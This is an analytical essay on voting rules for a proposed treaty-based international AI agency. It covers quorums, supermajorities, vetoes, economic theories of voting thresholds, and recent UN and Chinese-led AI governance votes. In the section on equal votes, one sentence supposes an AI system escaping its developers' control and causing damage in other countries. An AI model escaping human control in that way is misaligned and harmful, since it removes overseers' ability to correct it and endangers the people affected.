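# Voting rules and decision-making power in a proposed international AI agency

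## What would an AI agency vote on, and what voting rules exist?

An AI agency is a proposed body that states would create by treaty and give authority over advanced AI. Depending on the proposal, it would limit how developers train the most capable systems, inspect the data centres used for training, or order a training run to stop. As of December 2026, no body with such binding powers exists.

Several international forums on AI already exist. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their jobs are to assess evidence and build agreement between countries, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). The Dialogue meets next in May 2027. Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the Dialogue's openness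 to every country gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard for participants to agree on much. China has promoted a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026).

Some governments want more than a forum. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed, as Stanciuc noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres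 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The leaders did not say who would vote in the new institution or how votes would be counted, and Guterres did not either, as far as the reporting shows.

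### The decisions

Proposals for an international AI agency are usually modelled on nuclear institutions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases an International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards and inspects nuclear sites. The agency would write safety standards, monitor and inspect, and help to share the benefits of AI. Belfield contrasts it with an organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues, which would certify whole jurisdictions. Members of Belfield's agency would vote on whether a particular data centre complies, while members of the other organisation would vote on whether a country's regulator is good enough.

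Nobody has an agreed list of the decisions. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five arms-control and export-control arrangements for lessons about AI, and they left as future work the question of which decisions an AI institution should take, and how. But an agency with the full set of powers would face at least these:

- Setting or changing a training limit. Belfield describes 10^26 operations (the arithmetic steps that chips perform during training) as the emerging line above which a run gets extra scrutiny. Members might vote on moving it to 10^27.
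- Approving an inspection. One state suspects that a data centre in another is hosting an undeclared training run, and wants inspectors there this week.
- Finding a state in breach. Inspectors count 90,000 chips where the government had declared 100,000, and the members must decide whether this is bad bookkeeping or a violation.
- Ordering a halt. A company has started a run above the limit without permission, and the agency tells its government to shut the run down.
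- Electing the head. There are two candidates for director-general, one with American backing and one with Chinese.
- Passing the budget. The staff want twice as many inspectors, and somebody has to pay for them.
- Amending the treaty. Some members want to add chip factories to the places that inspectors may enter.

The agency would probably have to revisit the training limit more often than any other decision. Belfield expects the limit to rise over time so that it applies to only a few of the largest systems. But better algorithms can achieve the same ability with less compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI), which is a reason to lower the limit. A treaty centred on a compute threshold, such as the one *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes, therefore needs a way to keep the number up to date.

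### Who sits where

Most bodies of this type have three organs: an assembly of all member states, a smaller council of selected states that takes most of the decisions, and a secretariat of permanent staff under a director-general that does the daily work. The IAEA calls its assembly the General Conference. Its council, the Board of Governors, has 35 members, and some seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the ban on those weapons, has a conference of all its members and an Executive Council of 41.

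The reason for a council is mostly practical. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the General Conference meets once a year, plus any special sessions, while the Board meets whenever it decides to. Wasil and colleagues counted 178 IAEA member states in 2024, and an assembly of that size could not easily approve an inspection for the same week.

This division of labour also shifts power to the council. The IAEA's General Conference can approve the budget or return it to the Board with recommendations, but it cannot write its own. The Director General works under the Board's control, and the staff may not take instructions from any government. So a state with an equal vote in the assembly but no seat on the council can have little say, whatever majority the treaty requires.

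### The vocabulary of voting

International bodies use three kinds of voting rule. Unanimity requires every voting state to vote in favour. Majority voting gives each state one vote, and the larger side wins. Weighted voting gives states different numbers of votes, set by a formula or by negotiation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic trouble, uses a formula that measures the size of each economy, while EU governments once bargained over their weights. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note, puts the shares for the period after the Second World War at about 45% majority, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted. These figures leave out a lot of detail, because many organisations use several rules at once.

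A simple majority is more than half the votes. A supermajority is any required share above that, such as two thirds or 85%. A blocking minority is a group of states with just enough votes to defeat a proposal, and a veto is one state's power to defeat a proposal alone. Some vetoes are explicit rights, like those of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Others come from holding a large enough share of the votes. Amendments at the IMF need 85%, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to stop one by itself.

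Majority rules differ in which members they count. Some count only members "present and voting", which in UN practice leaves out states that abstain, meaning that they take part but vote neither yes nor no. Other rules count all members, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. A United Nations legal opinion from the time when the organisation had 150 members shows the difference. If the General Assembly was in session and wanted to hold a later session away from headquarters, the ordinary rule for its decisions applied, which counts only members present and voting. If the question came up between sessions, it needed an absolute majority of the membership, which meant 76 states, however few replied. The "present and voting" rule also allowed a UN committee to approve a draft resolution on AI governance in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, although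 79 is well under half of the 183 states that took part (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must attend before a meeting can decide anything. Suppose an AI agency has a council of 15 with a quorum of two thirds. Ten members are enough to hold a vote, and six are a majority of those present. If four of the ten abstain and the rule counts only members who vote, four votes are enough to pass a proposal. The table gives the number of votes in favour that a proposal needs under each rule.

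| Rule | All 15 vote | 10 attend and vote | 10 attend, 4 abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, present and voting | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Two thirds, present and voting | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Majority of all members | 8 | 8 | cannot pass |
| Two thirds of all members | 10 | 10 | cannot pass |
| Unanimity of those voting | 15 | 10 | 6 |

The IAEA Board follows the rules in the top row, with the same two-thirds quorum. At least 24 of its 35 members must attend, and 13 votes can then pass an ordinary decision.

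A quorum also lets a minority block a proposal by staying away. In the council of 15, six states that vote against a proposal lose by nine to six. If the same six stay away, only nine members attend, so the meeting has no quorum and cannot adopt the proposal. Blocking it by voting against would have taken eight states. Drafters who want a council to act quickly therefore have to consider the quorum as well as the majority required.

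One determined state can defeat a proposal under either consensus or unanimity, but consensus involves no vote. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and the decision stands if nobody formally does. A government that dislikes a text but doesn't want to be the one to block it can therefore stay silent under consensus, whereas a unanimity rule forces it to vote for the text or at least abstain in public. A body can also work by consensus when its formal rule is different. The IMF's Executive Board rarely takes formal votes, although each director holds a known number of votes. Presumably the directors can all work out who would win, and the states that would lose settle for what they can get.

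### Why one body has several rules

Voting rules can vary widely within one organisation, as they do at the IAEA. Its Board takes ordinary decisions by simple majority but needs a two-thirds majority to set the amount of the budget. According to Wasil and colleagues, appointing a Director General also takes two thirds of the Board, followed by the approval of the General Conference. The Conference needs a two-thirds majority to suspend a member's privileges. Amending the Statute takes two thirds of the Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of all member states, or 119 of 178. One such amendment has not yet entered into force, according to an IAEA leaflet urging governments to accept it.

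Forethought uses an explanation from the legal scholars Posner and Sykes for why some decisions require larger majorities than others. A larger required majority takes more effort to reach, but it reduces the harm to outvoted states because fewer states can be outvoted. Which effect matters more depends on the decision. Members can reverse a poor choice about an office building next year, so a low threshold does little damage. An amendment can change what a state agreed to when it joined, and few governments would sign a treaty that let a bare majority do that. Consistent with this explanation, Forethought finds the strictest rules for money, security and amendments. The Council of the EU, for example, decides many matters by a qualified majority but requires unanimity on tax and security.

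An AI agency fits this pattern badly in one respect. States would want a high voting threshold for a halt order, because it is a security decision about a very expensive asset, but it is also the decision that can least wait for weeks of persuasion. The budget and the choice of a director-general can wait while diplomats look for a wide majority, so the agency could borrow the IAEA's rules for them more or less unchanged.

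### Control and deadlock

A voting rule determines both who controls the outcome and how easily a vote ends in no action, and one can change without the other. Suppose all 15 members of the council described earlier attend, and each is as likely to vote yes as no, independently of the others. There are then 32,768 equally likely patterns of votes. Real states vote in blocs and bargain over the text beforehand, so the percentages below are not a forecast, but they show the effect of the rule alone. The AI powers here are the United States and China.

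| Rule in a council of 15 | Patterns in which the proposal passes | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | 50% | any 8 states |
| 4 votes for each AI power, 1 for each other state, simple majority | 50% | both AI powers and any 3 others, among other groups |
| One vote each, two thirds | 15% | any 6 states |
| One vote each, simple majority, veto for each AI power | 18% | either AI power, or any 8 states |
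| Unanimity | 0.003% | any 1 state |

Weighting the votes doesn't change how often the council deadlocks, but it greatly changes each state's voting power, meaning how often its vote changes the result. There are 21 votes in total, so one side always has at least 11, and half of the possible voting patterns still pass. In the equal council, each state's vote is decisive in about 21% of cases. In the weighted council, each AI power's vote is decisive in 49% of cases, and each other state's vote in 12%.

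Proposals fail about as often under the two-thirds rule as they do when the United States and China each have a veto. With vetoes, either country can block any proposal alone, but under the two-thirds rule the two together would need four more states to block one.

Whom a deadlock harms, and how much, depends on whether developers may train without a decision from the agency. If they may train whatever they like until the agency objects, a deadlock lets the run go ahead, and a state that wants to build needs only enough votes to block an objection. If the treaty forbids runs above the limit until the agency approves them, a deadlock stops the run, and states that want to wait need only enough votes to block approval.

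## Why do states accept some voting rules and refuse others?

A higher voting threshold protects a government from being outvoted but makes decisions harder to reach. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on this trade-off, and later writers have applied it to international organisations.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of deciding

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, imagine a person choosing a group's voting rule before knowing which side of future questions they will be on. This person expects some losses from decisions that go against them, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. These costs are highest if any single member can act for the whole group. For example, if any resident could order road repairs at public expense, everyone would order repairs to their own street and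 the town would spend too much on roads. External costs fall as more members have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because nobody would consent to their own loss.

Reaching agreement takes more time and effort as the voting threshold rises. The increase is slow at first, because if one member asks too much for its vote, the others can seek another member's vote instead. Near unanimity they have no alternative, so each member can hold out for most of the gains. Buchanan and Tullock also count the value of agreements the group never reaches as part of decision costs, so they think these costs might approach infinity in a large group.

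The best rule has the lowest total cost. Buchanan and Tullock draw the cost curves without numbers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a council has 15 members and a rule doesn't require the agreement of m of them. A state expects to lose 10m points under that rule, and the cost of deciding is 160/(m + 1) points.

| Votes required, out of 15 | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
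|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| 11 | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| 12 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 14 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| 15 | 0 | 160 | 160 |

The total is lowest at 12 votes. A simple majority has no special status in this theory, and Buchanan and Tullock remark that 51% of voters seems little better than 49%. The best threshold also depends on the subject of the vote. It rises to 14 if the cost of being outvoted quadruples, and falls to 8 if the cost of deciding quadruples, perhaps because delay is dangerous. A halt order could raise both costs, and if both quadruple, the best threshold is 12 again.

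The same reasoning explains why a state might refuse to join. Suppose the state in the table expects to lose 80 points if there is no agency. It would accept any threshold from 10 to 13 votes and stay out under any other. Buchanan and Tullock expect that when a group could take away something as valuable as property, people will insist on near-unanimity or prefer no collective decision. A government might feel the same way about an agency that could shut down its companies' data centres.

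Buchanan and Tullock admit that their theory has little relevance where one group is dominant and knows it. They write that such a group would never choose rules that gave everyone an equal part on purely economic grounds. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to AI, because the United States and China already know that most halt orders would apply to their companies, and most other governments know that few would apply to theirs. With the numbers above, a state that mainly fears a halt order would want a threshold of 14, and one that mainly fears delay would want 8.

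### Members, contributions and uncertainty

The political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, allow for such differences from the start. They assume that states design institutions deliberately to serve their own goals, and that states dislike risk. Institutions differ, in their scheme, in who belongs, which issues they cover, how far they centralise tasks, who controls them and how flexible they are. Koremenos and colleagues try to explain these differences by four features of the problem that states face:

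- how much states disagree over the division of the gains
- how strongly they are tempted to cheat
- how many states matter to the issue, and how unequal they are
- how uncertain states are about each other's behaviour, each other's preferences and the state of the world, meaning the consequences of what they do.

Koremenos and colleagues treat voting rules as part of how states control an institution, and they offer three conjectures about control. The first is that each state has less control as the number of members grows. The European Union moved towards qualified majority voting as it expanded, and its members accepted the loss of their own vetoes because the others lost theirs too. The second is that control becomes more unequal as members' contributions become more unequal. A contribution can be money, as at the IMF, or behaviour that the institution needs in order to succeed. The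 third is that states want more power to block decisions when they are uncertain about the state of the world, because a veto lets a single state stop a decision it did not foresee, and a supermajority rule lets a group of states do so.

Koremenos and colleagues did not formally derive these conjectures, and each one holds everything else constant. All three conditions would apply at once in an AI agency with worldwide membership. A large membership is a reason to abolish vetoes, uncertainty is a reason to keep them, and unequal contributions are a reason to give them to only a few states.

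The difficulty of voting rules is mostly intellectual, according to Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*. They think it tempting but mistaken to blame the great powers, because nobody has found a familiar rule that both permits efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. (Their own candidate is quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue costs a member more than the last. They doubt that states will adopt it soon.)

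As Forethought summarises their argument, Posner and Sykes consider members' differing interests and time horizons as well as the trade-off between decision costs and the risk of exploitation. They predict lower voting thresholds where members have similar interests, presumably because a majority will then seldom want something the minority hates. They also predict lower thresholds among patient states, which can accept a defeat today in return for later gains. They expect rich states to be more patient, so they predict the lowest thresholds in organisations made up only of rich states.

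An AI agency would probably do badly on both counts. The United States and China would often be on opposite sides, and the political scientist Bräuninger argues that visible, durable conflicts can make ordinary majority voting ineffective. Their wealth may not make them patient. If a government believes that a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, the prospect of winning a vote in three years is worth little to it.

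### When the losers can ignore the vote

A vote has no effect if the losing states ignore it, and usually nobody can force them to comply. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the economists Maggi and Morelli (2006) ask which voting rules can last under these conditions. Their 2003 draft analyzes a simple game in which members vote on a joint action that succeeds only if every member takes part. All members receive the same benefit, but their costs differ, and none knows in advance on which issues its own costs will be high.

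In the draft's two-member example, acting gives each member a benefit of 1. The cost is 0.5 for a member that favours the action and 1.2 for one that opposes it. When they disagree, acting gives one member a gain of 0.5 and the other a loss of 0.2. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both should agree, before they know which side each will be on, to act whenever either wants to.

After the vote, the losing member can save 0.2 by staying out. But it might take part anyway, because defecting would end future cooperation. Suppose each member has an even chance of favouring any proposal, independently of the other. In a quarter of rounds, both are in favour and gain 0.5 each. In half, they disagree and gain an average of 0.15 each. In the remaining quarter, both are opposed, so they do nothing and gain nothing. Cooperation is therefore worth an average of 0.2 a round to each member.

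The value of those future rounds depends on how patient a member is. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, all the future rounds together are worth 0.2 × *d* / (1 − *d*). When *d* is one half, this equals the gain from defecting, 0.2, so a member prefers to comply with a vote it has lost only when *d* is above one half.

Unanimity avoids the problem because the group acts only when every state wants to take part. In the example, unanimity is worth less, at 0.125 a round, but needs no enforcement. Maggi and Morelli conclude that sufficiently patient governments should use the majority rule with the highest average gains, and all others should use unanimity. A rule in between doesn't help. Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% leaves fewer states outvoted, but each outvoted state would gain just as much by defecting, and one defection is enough to ruin the action.

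Maggi and Morelli use the term "patience" broadly. A government has more reason to value future rounds if it expects to stay in power or if the organisation decides often. Majority rule is also easier to sustain when members have similar preferences, because cooperation is then more valuable. Payments to the losing side can help, although the winners may refuse to pay.

The model also gives a reason to use different voting rules for different subjects. A state that defects loses the same future cooperation whatever the issue, but gains more when the stakes are high. When states are moderately patient, the best arrangement is unanimity on sensitive issues and majority voting on technical ones. An AI agency might then change its reporting forms by majority vote but need unanimity to halt a training run.

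Maggi and Morelli assume that members have equal power, and of their assumptions this one fits AI worst. They discuss unequal power only briefly, suggesting without proof that the best rule might give vetoes to powerful members, which have less to lose if the organisation breaks up. Their model also assumes that collective action works only if every member takes part. A pause in frontier training would probably fail without either the United States or China, but it could work without a country that has no large data centres. Maggi and Morelli find that when partial participation can work and members are impatient, the best available rule lets willing members act without the others if enough are willing.

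### Evidence from existing organisations

The political scientists Blake and Payton assembled data on about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought's figures for how common majority, unanimity and weighted voting are come from their work. According to Forethought's summary, smaller organisations and security organisations were more likely to use unanimity, and how democratic the founding members were made no significant difference.

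The result on size agrees with the conjecture that each member has less control as membership grows, and with Maggi and Morelli's prediction that organisations under unanimity tend to be smaller. The result on security is what one would expect if high stakes lead to higher voting thresholds. Neither result settles which rule states would accept for an AI agency, because an agency with worldwide membership and the power to halt training would be both large and concerned with security.

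Almost all international organisations have official voting rules, as Lockwood Payton (2010) observes, but many often decide without a vote, so data on formal rules also miss part of what happens. The right to leave matters as well. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often in those with majority or weighted voting than in those with unanimity. They interpret free exit as insurance for weak states, which fear that stronger members will later change the policy against them.

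Powerful states seem to value being able to leave easily too. According to Forethought, Western governments accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 trade treaty, partly because they could easily withdraw. Easy withdrawal would be a damaging concession for an AI agency, since a state could leave just as the agency was about to stop a training run.

A survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) gives some evidence that demanding voting rules make organisations less effective. About 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations rated their own organisation. Forethought reports that delegates rated problem-solving lower where decisions required consensus, and higher where the secretariat had more autonomy. Forethought also lists features that raise perceived legitimacy, such as regional membership and access for non-state groups, and consensus is not among them.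 But the ratings are delegates' opinions, and states may choose consensus for the problems that are hardest to solve, so the survey can't show that consensus caused the lower ratings.

### Predictions for an AI agency

Each theory makes a prediction from a different feature of AI.

| Feature of AI | Predicted rule | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| A halt could destroy a very valuable asset | Near-unanimity | Buchanan and Tullock |
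| Delay could be dangerous | A lower threshold | Buchanan and Tullock |
| Two states dominate development | More control for those two | Koremenos and colleagues |
| More than 100 possible members | Less control for each state | Koremenos and colleagues |
| Nobody knows what the next systems will do | More power to block | Koremenos and colleagues |
| The main members have opposed interests | A higher threshold | Posner and Sykes |
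| Nobody can force the AI powers to comply | Unanimity on high-stakes decisions, or vetoes for the powerful | Maggi and Morelli |

The sharpest disagreement is over supermajorities. For Buchanan and Tullock, a threshold such as 12 of 15 can be the best compromise, whereas in Maggi and Morelli's model it makes decisions harder to pass than a lower majority would and does nothing to make an outvoted state comply. Which view is right for AI depends on who is outvoted. Little changes if Portugal loses a vote on the training limit and ignores the result, but the limit may collapse if the United States does the same. A supermajority could therefore work among the other members, but high-stakes decisions might also need the agreement of both AI powers. That requirement would have a serious drawback, because neither government is likely to agree to many halts of its own companies' work.

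Uncertainty gives every state a reason to want a veto, including the 100 or so that contribute little, but an agency with that many vetoes could hardly decide anything. Small states would have to accept weaker protection, such as the ability to form a blocking minority together.

### Do states really design these rules?

Many voting rules seem to result from bargaining more than from an effort to find the best design. One example comes from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. If its members could not agree unanimously, an important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members. According to Forethought, the 12.5% fell to 8.5% after 60 days for some decisions, so that the Europeans couldn't block them indefinitely. No theory of efficient design would produce those figures. Realists in international relations go further and see institutions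 as little more than expressions of state power. Drafters also copy older bodies, and most plans for an AI agency borrow from the IAEA.

Koremenos and colleagues reply that governments would not fight so hard over rules that had no effect. Rules also outlast the balance of power that produced them. Germany and Japan later became much stronger but could not reverse the 1944–45 decision that left them without permanent seats on the Security Council. Copying a feature can be sensible when it has worked well in a similar setting.

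The reply is only partly convincing. The large American vote at the IMF fits the theory and the realist view equally well, because the theory also counts unequal power among its causes. The link between small membership and unanimity is better evidence for the theory, since bargaining strength alone doesn't obviously explain it. Bargaining probably settles details such as Intelsat's 12.5%, while the design problem limits which rules enough states will accept.

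Similarity of setting matters when copying the IAEA's voting rules. The IAEA's Board can take ordinary decisions by simple majority, but it cannot force a state to comply. When it finds a state in breach, it refers the case to the Security Council. The United States and China might tolerate being outvoted in a body like that but still refuse the same rule in an agency that could order a halt.

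## What would one vote per state do in an AI agency?

The UN General Assembly, the best-known international body that decides by majority, gives every member one vote. An AI agency with the same rule would give Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, as much say over a training limit as the United States or China.

### Where the rule comes from

One vote per state rests on sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing whatever their size or power. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, bases the UN on this principle, and Article 18 gives each member one vote in the General Assembly. "Important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, the budget and the admission or expulsion of members, need two thirds of the members present and voting. Everything else needs a simple majority. A simple majority can also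 add new categories to the two-thirds list, so an AI agency that copied Article 18 would let a bare majority decide whether a halt order counts as an important question.

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave each member one vote but required unanimity for most decisions, so a majority could not impose them on the rest. The UN's founders kept equal votes in the General Assembly but replaced unanimity with majority voting. The great powers could accept this because most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and because five of them had a veto in the Security Council, which can give binding orders. The United States also had little reason to fear being outvoted in the Assembly in 1945, because 20 of the 51 founding members were Latin American states that usually voted with it.

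Many UN agencies adopted one vote per state, including the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies. The main exceptions are the IMF and the World Bank, which lend out money that their members have put in. The rule is practical because negotiators don't need to agree on a formula for weighting votes.

Even in the UN General Assembly, a state can lose its vote under Article 19 of the UN Charter if its unpaid contributions reach two years' worth. Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had recently paid enough to fall below that limit, according to an early 2026 UN press release, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. An AI agency could likewise take away a state's vote for failing to declare data centres.

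### The arithmetic for 193 members

Suppose all 193 UN members belong to an AI agency and vote. The population shares below are the lowest possible, because they come from adding up the populations of the smallest members, using 2024 estimates.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Smallest share of world population that could supply them | Votes the United States and China would need from others to block |
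|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 97 | about 3.5% | 95 |
| Two thirds | 129 | about 9% | 63 |

The 65 smallest members, enough to block a two-thirds decision, have under 1% of the world's people between them.

Compute is harder to count but is probably distributed even more unevenly. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain mainly in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Together, those two countries would have about 1% of the votes. If, as seems likely, no more than 64 members have significant AI computing capacity, the other 129 could form a two-thirds majority with almost none.

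I don't expect these extreme cases to occur, because the 97 smallest members include Norway, Belarus and Nicaragua, which were on opposite sides of the UN's latest vote on AI.

 

A single state's vote would matter little under this rule. On the same assumptions as for the council of 15 described earlier, it would change the result of a simple-majority decision in about 6% of cases, compared with 21% in that council. A bloc of 27 states that always voted together, as the members of the European Union often do, would change the result in about 96% of cases. Equal votes would therefore give the most power to whoever can hold a large group together. The Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members and could reach a two-thirds majority alone if they ever all voted together.

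### How states have voted on AI

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote, according to UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). It also supported a resolution on military AI in 2024, but voted against a similar one in 2025, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation warned of a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology".

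In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence for the UN. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's proposed list, which passed by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it believed that the expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. It quotes an American diplomat as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate."

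The panel only writes reports, which may explain the wide margin. In November 2026, states split far more evenly over a text about who should lead on AI governance. Russia introduced it, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, in the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and financial questions. The committee approved it 79 to 57. EconoTimes, working from the UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets such as Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), report 42.

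The draft has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military AI. It supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, affirms the UN's central coordinating role, and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. It also stresses technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that it would limit training runs.

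Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) reports that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour. Mexico also voted in favour, but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Cuba argued that developing countries need a real part in setting the rules.

Among the opponents, the United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. It presumably meant open-source software, since RAPSI mentions complaints during the negotiations that open source received too much attention. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, thought the text prejudged a separate UN process on digital policy. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted no. Zambia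 abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), Russia's deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed the procedural complaints as pretexts for delay, especially over technology sharing and development aid. Russian state media are not neutral on this. But RAPSI also reports that Russia removed the most contested passages before the vote and the opponents still voted no, so they probably objected to more than the wording. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026.

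The draft would have failed under a two-thirds rule. With 57 states against, it would have needed 114 votes in favour, and it received 79. The result also shows that real majorities can be far from the extreme cases in the table. Russia, its four co-sponsors and the seven other supporters named above cast only 12 of the 79 votes, but they have about 45% of the world's population.

For an AI agency, the content of the draft may matter more than the vote count. The majority in November wanted access to the technology, whereas people who worry about equal voting often imagine many small states shutting down American and Chinese laboratories. An agency controlled by that majority might put more effort into spreading AI than into restraining it, which would disappoint supporters of a halt as much as it would annoy the AI powers.

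### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded its own AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Governments signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Of the first 29 signatories, 12 were Asian and 10 African, and the others included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The United States is not a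 member.

The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep the development of AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its priorities so far are to form practical partnerships and help developing countries build their own AI capabilities. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The ministry's description does not cover the organisation's organs or voting rule, and following the Charter's purposes does not commit it to equal votes.

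If the 38 founders did have one vote each, 20 could pass a decision by simple majority and 26 by two thirds. China might not mind, because it would seldom need to outvote the others. It proposed the organisation and hosts it, and most of the founders joined for help that China is well placed to give. A leading state gives up little by accepting an equal vote when the other members depend on it and the organisation cannot order it to stop anything. China would give up much more by accepting the same rule in an agency with power over Chinese data centres.

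### The case for equal votes

Most governments have had no part in writing the rules for AI so far. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly developing countries, were not represented in seven major AI governance initiatives. António Guterres told the launch conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). A government would find it easier to accept a limit on its own future data centres if it had voted on that limit.

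But a vote is of little use to a government that cannot prepare for it. Zambia complained about money for taking part, and a small diplomatic mission would struggle to judge whether a training limit should move from 10^26 to 10^27 operations. One vote per state would also represent people unequally, since India has about 145,000 times as many people as Tuvalu but would have the same vote. Advocates of equal votes can propose that the agency pay for delegates and technical advice, but they have no comparable answer to unequal representation, except that governments have accepted it in the Assembly for 80 years.

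Another argument is that everyone affected by a decision should have to consent to it. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could do damage in countries with no data centres, so those countries have a stake in whether the training run goes ahead. But the losses from a halt fall very unevenly, and most members could vote for one and lose little, much as Buchanan and Tullock's residents order road repairs that others pay for. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority for a halt, but it hardly justifies leaving the other 191 states out of the decision.

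Equal votes also avoid a permanent ranking of states. The balance of AI capability can change within a few years, while treaties last for decades, and a rule that ignores capability doesn't need revising when that balance changes. Power can still shift under equal votes as new members join. The UN's membership grew from 51 to 193, largely through decolonisation, and the United States lost its dependable majority in the Assembly even though Article 18 did not change. A government that joined an AI agency relying on the votes of its current allies would be taking the same risk.

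### The case against

The most serious objection is that the AI powers would stay out. The United States voted against a panel that only writes reports, so it seems unlikely to accept halt orders from the same 193 states. Supporters of equality can reply that American diplomats complained about the UN's mandate and about central control, and would presumably dislike a powerful agency under any voting rule. The United States also took its own resolution to the Assembly in 2024, so a later administration might be more willing to join. Equal votes would still make it harder to persuade the United States. An agency could start without it, as China's organisation has, but its inspectors could not then enter American data centres.

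Critics add that the Assembly's record proves little, because its resolutions on AI are not binding and states can freely vote for a text that requires nothing of them. One reply is that even a recommendation can create something useful, such as the scientific panel, which exists despite the American vote against it. Chatham House similarly argues that the Global Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China but can help other countries agree on shared terms and safety baselines.

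The UN budget better shows what happens when equal votes are binding, because the Assembly decides what each member must pay. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum amendment, which cut the American share from 25% to 20% unless the UN gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to their contributions. The Assembly kept equal votes but agreed the next year to seek consensus on the budget at an earlier stage, which gave the largest contributors more influence in practice. Members of an AI agency might likewise keep equal votes but avoid using them against the AI powers, which could also withdraw.

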